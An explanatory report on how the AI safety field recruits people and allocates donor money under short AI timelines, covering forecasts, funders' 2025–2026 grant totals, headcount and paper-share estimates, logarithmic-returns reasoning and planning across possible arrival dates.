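# Recruiting People and Allocating Donor Money in AI Safety When Transformative AI May Come Soon

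## The field, its funders and the meaning of short timelines

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. It is small and young, and a few wealthy donors fund much of the work outside the AI companies. Many people in the field think that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive within a few years. If so, a student who starts a doctorate today may finish too late to help, and a donor who saves money for 2035 may find nothing useful left to fund. But if transformative AI arrives later, a field that spends everything now could lack both trained people and savings when it needs them. Strategists therefore argue about whom to recruit, which work to fund and how fast to spend.

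Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces the field back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task, but in 2005 it turned to the dangers of AGI instead. In the 2010s the community around it drew closer to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to choose careers and charities. Campos and Schiff distinguish this community from the AI ethics community, whose members concentrate on bias, transparency and power, although both worry about privacy, misinformation and lost jobs. They also note that donors get little feedback on which strategies work, because some of the harms may only appear in the future.

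### What people in the field do, and for whom

Technical researchers study the AI systems themselves. Some look inside a model to find out how it computes its answers (interpretability), some test it for dangerous abilities (evaluations), and some work on getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend (alignment). Security specialists protect the models and the companies' computers from intruders. They are in demand. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, cites an analysis in which AI companies sought information-security skills in nearly half of their vacancies on one large job board.

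Governance and policy staff do legal and policy research, lobby legislators, and write internal rules or handle compliance at AI companies. They often have less choice than technical staff about where to live. American policy work usually means living in or near Washington, and European Union work means living in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance.

Operations staff handle contracts, salaries, recruitment and events. Field-builders enlarge or improve the field through courses, career advice and fellowships (paid, selective programmes of several months in which newcomers do a project under a mentor). Zurek observes that organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from any industry, but usually want programme managers and field-builders who already know AI safety. Grantmakers, who find, assess and recommend grants, are a separate and very small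 profession.

These people work for four kinds of employer. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund their own safety teams. Nonprofits depend heavily on donors and include most of the training programmes, as well as research groups such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Universities employ academic researchers, and governments hire staff for regulators and policy offices.

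### The main funders

- Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give, and also runs funds of its own.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, funds work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and the safety of AI models among other causes.
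- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on the misuse of AI, cooperation between advanced AI systems and the welfare of AI systems.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on the advice of part-time recommenders.
- Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, uses the same procedure and plans four rounds a year.
- Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, supports mainly academic research.
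- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps.
- The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals and new projects, and in April 2026 was looking for new leadership.
- Manifund runs an open platform on which individual grantmakers make their own decisions in public.
- BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making small, fast grants in 2026.

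There are fewer independent sources of money than names on the list. Tallinn and Moskovitz both put money into Lightcone Commons, and Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot. New donors may come from Anthropic, where the founders and some employees have pledged to give away part of their wealth.

### What "short timelines" means

In this field, "timelines" means a person's probability distribution over the date when some AI milestone arrives. For example, in August 2026 Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to take over the work of software engineers by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). His median, the date by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not, is therefore before 2030. His timelines are short, meaning that the median is within about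 five years, but he still gives a 20% chance that the milestone comes after January 2035 or never. The group's mathematical model had given 70% and nearly 90% for the same dates, and Halstead lowered both figures because he thought them too confident.

A single year leaves out most of what a timeline forecast contains. The AI Futures Project became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs away in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the median forecast of the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved to 2028 by publication. He still considered 2027 the single most likely year (his mode), and other team members had later medians. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the project objected to newspaper articles that had treated 2027 as a confident prediction. A forecaster's median can also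 change a lot over time. In the project's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020 and 2027 by December 2022, though the questions behind these numbers were not identical.

Forecasters also have different events in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen things that people may be timing, among them the first AI with certain abilities, the first effects in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project forecasts abilities, and its updates use three milestones:

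- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: roughly, a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: an AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

The AI Futures Project published forecasts in April (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), August and November. In the November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates much earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability for the full automation of AI research and development, with a warning that the guess is "pretty reflectively unstable". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters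 Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports on a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and members of the public. Its demanding definition of AGI requires the AI to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
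| Kokotajlo, for AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, for AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, as reported by Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
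| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Redwood Research | Before November 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AGI | Median 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |

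In its August and November forecasts, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Anyone who expects governments or companies to do so would expect later dates.

The simplest of the August methods shows how such a date is calculated and how much it depends on the inputs. Lifland and colleagues begin with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If the present uplift is instead 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as something like a lower bound, the same calculation takes 8.9 doublings and gives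 a date in the spring of 2030. Part of the evidence for a high present uplift is a survey of Anthropic employees, who the forecasters suspect overestimated it. The forecasts also depend on intuition. In a post for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that his biggest difference with Kokotajlo, outside the model's explicit parameters, was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far coding agents had to go.

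METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the main reason the group changed its forecasts between August and November. METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). In Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The group then extrapolated in several ways. A straight-line projection of "research taste", the skill of choosing which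 ideas and experiments to pursue, put the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027, while a projection from employees' own estimates of their uplift put it in mid-2028.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in several ways. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusion. Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

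Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* rejects the extrapolations altogether. Naam argues that AI systems used inside OpenAI and Google complete far shorter tasks than the benchmark trends imply. He also says that the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than in the *AI 2027* scenario. This evidence deserves weight because real work is messier than a benchmark. But it doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, since Naam uses little or no data from that company, which had not published comparable detail. OpenAI and Google may be progressing more slowly than Anthropic, or METR's benchmark scores may overstate what Anthropic's models do in practice.

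The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are about two decades later. Its bar for AGI is far higher than the bar for an Automated Coder, and its panel answered months before METR's report came out, but neither fact explains the whole gap, since Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding a milestone as the institute's AGI. The median year of 2050 also understates the experts' scepticism, because it is conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance of being met, so a typical expert gives AGI by 2050 a chance of roughly half of 80%, or 40%. This is approximate because medians taken across people do not multiply exactly.

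There is no consensus on 2050 either. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's questions are also worth reading closely, because the institute revised its first report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how it had presented a question about the panel's own later judgement.

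### Constraints, margins and counterfactuals

An organisation is talent-constrained when a lack of suitable people limits it more than a lack of money, and funding-constrained when the reverse is true. For example, a research group is talent-constrained if it could pay five junior researchers but cannot find anyone to supervise them, and funding-constrained if it has an excellent candidate ready to start but no money for a salary.

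Neither label fits the whole field. According to Zurek, fellowships produce many junior technical researchers, while employers struggle to find senior ones who can set a direction and supervise others. Openings in operations and field-building often draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Zurek found mostly anecdotes about leaders and founders. A shortage of people can also look like a shortage of money, since a good project may go without a grant because no grantmaker had time to consider it. Zurek acknowledges that the evidence relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot. Employers' complaints also partly reflect where they look for candidates. Zurek wrote that almost no pool of experienced field-builders exists outside AI safety, and a commenter replied that the environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands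 of organisers. Zurek told another critic that such people exist but employers have no obvious place to find them.

Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar or person, rather than the average good done by each. Suppose a fellowship has ten good mentors, each with time for two fellows. Its twenty fellows may do very well on average, but a twenty-first may learn almost nothing because no mentor has time for them. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme or grant. If eight of ten fellows go on to jobs in AI safety, and six of the eight would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship added two people to the field, and a donor who hears only about the eight will overestimate its impact fourfold.

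These quantities affect two decisions. People who run training programmes and hiring rounds must decide how to divide recruiting effort between students who need years of preparation and experienced people who could contribute sooner but are harder to attract. Donors and their grantmakers must decide what to fund, and whether to spend now or save money for later. On timelines like Halstead's, the better-than-even chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030 favours people and projects that can produce results quickly, but the one-in-five chance that it arrives after January 2035 is a reason to keep training students and to hold some money in reserve.

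## How many people and how much money: the evidence on neglectedness

A problem is neglected when it gets few resources relative to its importance. Donors look for neglected problems because the best projects there may still lack money, whereas in a crowded field somebody has usually funded them already. People who want more money and talent in AI safety often cite the field's size. About 1,100 people worked on it in 2025, and the larger donors gave it somewhat over half a billion dollars that year. Both numbers are rough, and funding from these donors may triple in 2026.

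### Counting the people

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that 300 people worked on technical AI safety and 100 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. By 2025 his estimates had risen to 600 and 500, a total of 1,100, as he noted in the comments on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one person.

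McAleese searched the web for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and guessed how many safety staff each had from its team page, LinkedIn and publications. His first list had 68 active technical organisations with 620 staff in total, and 45 non-technical ones with 489.

Readers who worked at some of these places found both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical safety staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10. A reader at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on topics relevant to transformative AI. The Berkeley researcher also pointed out that the list omitted many Chinese institutes and everyone who does safety research without calling it that. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organisations and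 used the total to estimate the size of the field. He had suspected earlier that safety work in universities was growing faster than his figures showed.

The growth rate is even less certain. The count rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or 40% a year, but some of that rise comes from a more thorough search. The curve McAleese fitted to his technical data rises only 21% a year, which is probably too low because he assumed that every organisation started with its present staff. He counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, for example. If the 40% rate continued, the field had about 1,500 people by September 2026. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the expected number of graduates from fellowships alone at 2,000 to 2,500 in 2026. Many of those fellows must be leaving the field, moving from one fellowship to the next, or working in places that McAleese's list does not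 cover.

### Safety's share of AI research

Counting published papers picks up some of the people McAleese missed. For several years, the usual estimate was that safety made up 2% of AI research. That figure came from *The state of global AI research*, which Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) based on data up to 2022. ETO defined safety broadly, including work beyond existential risk, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. With another year of data, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found an especially large jump in safety research in 2023, from a low base.

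Newer studies find a larger share. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as safety research, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 data do not yet include NeurIPS. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

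One possible reason the newer studies found a higher share than ETO's 2% is that they cover leading conferences, where safety may be more popular than elsewhere, while ETO looked at AI research of all kinds. A looser definition does not explain the difference, because Silva counted only work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and put fairness and ordinary reliability in other categories. Labels for borderline papers are also uncertain. When Silva ran a second language model over a sample, the two models' labels matched for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics research. The match fell to 85% on whether that concern was central to the paper, and a good part of that agreement could arise by chance.

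Most of these papers come from outside the organisations that McAleese counted. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* searched the full text of safety papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, fellowships and funders. It found a link in five of nine papers from 2019 and in 150 of 954 (16%) from 2026, though it probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Chinese universities supply part of the outside work. ETO's *AI safety* tables for 2019 to 2024 rank Tsinghua University second to Carnegie Mellon in number of safety articles, and show China's annual output growing by 365%, against 66% for the United States.

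So AI safety looks much less neglected when measured by papers than by people at dedicated organisations. The size of the difference depends on whether the papers from outside those organisations address the risks donors worry about, which none of these studies measured. The conference study doesn't score papers for relevance to existential risk, because language models judged it badly and people sometimes contradicted one another. It also leaves out blog posts, reports, workshop papers and preprints, where much of the dedicated organisations' work appears.

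### What the funders give

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects figures for thirteen funders, last updated on 1 November. This report has not yet mentioned three of them. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Asia and Europe. The GTR AI Safety Fund distributes money from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026.

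| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Planned spending on all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; over $130M in grants nearing completion in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit for all its causes |
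| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100M | Target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected total of the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | About $0 | $11M | Grants up to November, extrapolated |
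| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | About $10M | €50M promised over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Donations up to November, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Mostly the old fund's remaining money |

The columns add up to about $566 million and $1,852 million, but both totals count some money twice. The overlaps include Coefficient's support for BlueDot, $29 million that Dustin Moskovitz put into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, and most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money, which went to Lightcone Commons. Manifund thinks the overlaps are too small to make an important difference.

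The Coefficient row is a bigger problem, since it makes up more than half of the 2026 total and compares two different things. The $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two public lists of grants, one for AI ($324 million) and one for catastrophic risks more broadly ($85 million). The $1 billion for 2026 is a plan for catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. By 1 November the same two lists showed $287 million for 2026. They omit some very large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. Adding the known omissions brings the documented total to roughly $530 million. This is a low estimate, since more grants will appear as Coefficient publishes older ones.

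Other rows are uncertain too. The OpenAI Foundation had still not published its list of AI grants in November. The running total on Longview's website grew quickly in the first half of the year, and the July estimate of $350 million simply doubled that growth. Macroscopic's $100 million covers animal welfare as well as AI.

Manifund also runs Trace, a public database of grants. It tracked $2.8 billion in AI safety funding when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August 2026, and $3.5 billion by November. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels, and that the totals for funders who don't report their grants are guesses. Even so, if the 2026 forecasts are about right, donors will give roughly half as much this year as Trace has recorded since 2007.

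Advocates of more safety funding often compare such sums with the cost of building AI. The largest technology companies spend several hundred billion dollars a year on data centres and other equipment, much of it for AI. That is hundreds of times what all thirteen funders expect to give. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) compares spending within the companies and finds that safety roles look like "a rounding error".

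The ratio is good evidence that society as a whole puts little into safety, but almost no evidence about the value of another million dollars. Data centres are expensive because of their chips and electricity, and safety research may need far fewer data centres. If the companies doubled their capital spending next year, the ratio would halve, but a grantmaker would face the same list of unfunded projects. Faster AI progress could make those projects more urgent, which is a separate reason to fund them. Headcounts have the same weakness, because some problems need far more people than others. McAleese gave the examples of the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which took one, when a reader compared his total with the 690,900 people in green jobs in the United Kingdom.

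### From neglectedness to the value of the next dollar

To get from past spending to the value of the next dollar, one needs an assumption about returns. The usual choice is logarithmic. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that when nobody knows how difficult a problem is, the expected benefit B of working on it often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources R:

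B = k log R + c

Here k and c are constants. This relationship might hold, for example, when a donor has no idea whether a problem will cost $1 million, $10 million or $100 million to solve. Each tenfold increase in spending then has about the same chance of solving it, but costs ten times as much as the one before. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole research fields, which contain many separate problems. The slope of the curve, which is the marginal value of spending, is k/R, so doubling the spending halves the good that the next dollar does.

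We can apply this to the four largest funders in the table, which together gave $499 million in 2025 and expect to give $1,550 million in 2026. Other things equal, the next dollar in 2026 is worth about 32% (499/1,550) of what it was worth in 2025. The figure would be 29% using July's higher number for Longview, or 46% if Coefficient's AI spending came to only $530 million.

The assumed curve affects the answer at least as much as the data do. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Coefficient (then Open Philanthropy) has said it tends to treat returns to grantmaking as "logarithmic by default", perhaps mainly for mathematical convenience. The post describes a more general family of curves, called isoelastic, on which marginal value is proportional to 1/R^η, with logarithmic returns as the case η = 1. In 2021, Open Philanthropy used η = 0.375 for GiveWell,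 which recommends global health charities. With that exponent, the next dollar for AI safety would keep about 65% of its value.

The exponent η depends on how many projects are only slightly worse than the best ones. If a funder starts accepting projects half as cost-effective as before, it can spend twice as much money when η = 1 and about six times as much when η = 0.375. GiveWell's figure may not carry over to AI safety, because a funder there can run out of competent applicants long before it runs out of ideas.

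It is also unclear whether R should be annual or cumulative spending. The example uses annual spending, as if each year started from nothing. But progress on a problem of unknown difficulty depends on everything spent on it so far, which suggests using the cumulative total. If donors had spent $2 billion before 2026 and added $1,550 million during the year, the total would rise by 78% and the next dollar would keep 56% of its value. The best measure is probably somewhere between the two, because past spending becomes less useful over time, as when research on a 2020 language model may not help much with a 2026 one.

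The assumption that other things are equal leaves out the most. Returns can rise for a while when a field is too small. The logarithmic curve gives the first dollar an almost unlimited value, which can't be right, because a dollar does little in a field with no researchers to hire. Some projects also have a minimum size. An evaluation group may need engineers, secure computers and access to several companies' models before it can produce anything. Coefficient seems to believe in larger organisations, because its call for new founders, Project Tailwind, offers $20 million to more than $200 million at the final stage. But the funder's confidence doesn't show that the organisations will use the money well.

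Better AI could also raise k, the amount of good that a given proportional increase in spending does. A safety team that can use AI agents for its experiments has a new way to spend money without hiring. Some donors already give computing power. Nvidia, for example, has promised $250 million worth over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents. k would have to triple within a year to cancel the fall to 32%. That would be a very large increase, though not an absurd one on the shortest timelines, and shorter timelines could also make early work more valuable.

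Applications show more directly what the next dollar would buy. In July 2026 grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, distributed $1 million among 33 of 581 applicants. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of them, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main round after estimating $14–28 million. Its evaluators may have found more good projects than they expected, or the total may have been higher only because Moskovitz had joined as a second funder. These figures are consistent with a fall in marginal value, because endorsed projects can go unfunded even as the average quality of the next project declines. If marginal value started very high and fell to a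 third of that level, it might still exceed what a donor could achieve elsewhere.

### Which subfields are most neglected

A total for the whole field can hide a crowded area next to an empty one. In the conference papers, researchers concentrate on a few topics. Silva found that interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72% of safety papers. Four topics closer to the catastrophic risks that motivate many donors account for just 28 papers out of 2,182:

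- scheming and deception by AI systems, with 14 papers
- evaluations of dangerous capabilities, with 11
- control, meaning measures that limit the damage an AI can do even if it works against its developers, with 2
- biological risk, with 1

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also reports very few papers on control (9) and biological risk (3), but it finds 55 on dangerous capabilities and 34 on scheming. The same four topics make up 4.3% of its total (101 papers), compared with 1.3% of Silva's. Some of the gap comes from the inclusion of 2026, and some presumably from how each study defined the topics. The paper also adds counts for AI welfare (2) and model organisms (5), which are models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait to study it.

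A small number of conference papers doesn't necessarily mean that little work is being done. Researchers in control and dangerous-capability evaluation often work at companies, government institutes or nonprofits, and may have little reason to submit to academic conferences. Some findings on biological risk are unsafe to publish. The counts are better evidence that academics have not taken up these topics than that the topics are neglected overall. This matters to donors who hope universities will do the work without special funding.

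Silva argues that safety research defines catastrophe in a way that excludes harms Black and African-diaspora communities already suffer. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and none name these communities. The classification rules partly explain these results, because they put most work on social bias in the ethics category. Silva acknowledges this and offers a measure that does not depend on the categories. Of 254 papers that focus on race, three use safety vocabulary to describe the harm. For a funder, it may matter more that only 77 papers in the whole collection, about 0.1%, name Black communities, so the work is rare in either category.

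Other claims of neglect are based on hiring. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds very few programmes that train the security specialists AI companies want, although, according to the paper, AI systems good at hacking may soon change what the work requires. In governance, it identifies a shortage of experienced political operators and of people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Its evidence there is thin because the most thorough public source dates from 2023 and the newer data are unpublished. Manifund reports that Astralis considers safety capacity and international cooperation neglected in Asia, including China, and governance capacity neglected in Europe. Astralis has a broad view of both regions, but it raises money for this work and so has an interest in calling it neglected. The ETO tables suggest that China lacks funding from these donors, or links with Western groups,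 more than it lacks research papers.

### Safety work inside AI companies

All of these estimates leave out most of what AI companies themselves spend on safety. McAleese listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, guessing partly from each company's published research. A reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40. Olson suggests that the people working on AI safety might fit on "a single transatlantic flight", which would mean a few hundred at most.

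*Have we already lost?* (2026) offers the personal judgement that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. This is hard to reconcile with McAleese's count of 40 people at Anthropic out of 620. McAleese may have missed most of Anthropic's safety staff, or the judgement may give a few outstanding researchers enormous weight.

Publication counts do not settle how much of their research AI companies devote to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to classify 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from their titles. But a company can publish its safety research and keep its capabilities work secret, and titles do not show what each project cost. It is also unclear what should count as safety research, since training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

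The size of this unknown affects the worked example. Suppose companies employed 500 safety staff at $2 million each, including computing power, for a total of $1 billion a year. Both inputs are guesses. If that total stayed the same in 2025 and 2026, overall spending would have risen from about $1.5 billion to $2.55 billion, and the next dollar would keep 59% of its value instead of 32%. If company spending tripled along with donations, the figure would again be 32%. A donor who funds interpretability should probably include company spending, because companies do much of the same work. The 32% figure is more relevant to a donor who funds independent evaluations of those companies, or advice to the governments that regulate them, because the companies' own teams are a poor substitute for outside scrutiny.

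## Which arrival dates to plan for

The value of a grant or a career also depends on when transformative AI arrives, because good preparation for 2035 may be useless if it arrives in 2028. Planning only for the most likely date would often be a mistake. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) illustrates this with a forecast Daniel Kokotajlo made in early 2026. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later dates. By this forecast, someone who prepared only for the next term, the most likely period, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

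### Probability multiplied by leverage

Leverage is how much a given effort improves the outcome if a particular scenario occurs. The effort's expected benefit is its leverage multiplied by the probability of that scenario.

Suppose transformative AI has a 0.25 probability of arriving early and a 0.5 probability of arriving in some middle period, with the rest covering later dates or never. A year of research aimed at the middle scenario would cut the risk of disaster there by 0.02 percentage points, for an expected reduction of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 points. To be equally worthwhile, a year aimed at the early scenario must cut the risk there by twice as much, 0.04 points, since 0.25 × 0.04 is also 0.01. If it would cut the risk by 0.06 points, it is the better choice, even though early arrival is half as likely.

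Not everyone should move to the early scenario, because leverage falls as more people work on the same scenario. With logarithmic returns, the marginal value of effort is pk/R, where p is the scenario's probability and R is the effort already going into it. A field does the most good when this marginal value is the same for every scenario, so it should divide effort in proportion to pk. In the example, the early scenario should get a third of the effort spent on the two if k is the same for both, and half if k is twice as high for the early one.

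### The case for leaning towards early arrival

Cotton-Barratt argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that scenarios where AI arrives early deserve more work than their probability alone would suggest. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on safety by then, so each extra person adds more. People working today are also the only ones who can prepare for early arrival, because those who start later can help only if AI arrives late.

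For example, take a team of ten who expect AI in either three years or nine. If they divide the first three years equally, each scenario gets 15 person-years. But if AI has not arrived by then, they can give the next six years entirely to the later scenario, which ends up with 75. Even if they ignore the later scenario for the first three years, it still gets 60 person-years, twice as many as the early one. However, they can't put off work that takes more than six years.

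Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon", S) with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later", L). His first model gives the value v of extra work on one problem relative to the other:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is the relevance of today's work, and r is the total work the problem will have received by the time anyone needs the solution. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They considered early arrival much less likely than later arrival, but thought today's work more relevant to it and expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work. The product of the medians is 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on later arrival.

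This model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes nearly the opposite, that work on each problem grows exponentially and anyone who raises the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, a lasting 1% increase is worth the same whether the deadline is near or far, so work on early arrival loses the advantage it had in the first model. The answer then depends on the probabilities and on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable.

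Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the models, and concluded that they "weakly suggest" more focus on early arrival. The ranges of the estimates are wide enough to support almost any answer. In the first model, multiplying the lowest figures for each ratio gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. He also warned that returns might diminish at a different rate, which could change the conclusions substantially.

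Early arrival now looks much more likely. Cotton-Barratt's early period ended in 2035, and forecasters such as Halstead now think AI will probably be able to replace software engineers well before then. With those odds, preparing for arrival before 2035 would be the better choice under both models. But strategists now disagree mostly about dates within that period, such as 2027 or 2035.

### MacAskill and Taylor's three scenarios

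Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares these dates directly. It is a rough research note by William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Mia Taylor. Their scenarios differ in when AI can do all AI research and development without human help. They compare only the leverage in each scenario and set aside how likely each one is.

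| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, perhaps through a new company or a government project | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| Progress after automation | Rapid, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
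| The wider world | Little use of AI outside software, no binding international agreements | A decade of experience with AI at today's level or above | AI deeply integrated into the economy |
| The safety field | Rich, but unable to use most of its money well in time | Eight more years to learn and grow | Eighteen more years to learn and grow, perhaps with few great opportunities left |

People who favour planning for the 2027 scenario usually argue that it is more neglected and that the risk of AI taking over is higher in it. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points but add that a longer wait gives the field time to grow. They report that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If AI safety work grew at those rates from the start of 2026, the field would do roughly 8 to 15 times as much new work by the end of 2035 as by the end of 2027. This growth makes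 the 2027 scenario far more neglected, but it also means that a researcher who trains others, or a donor who invests, could contribute much more by 2035.

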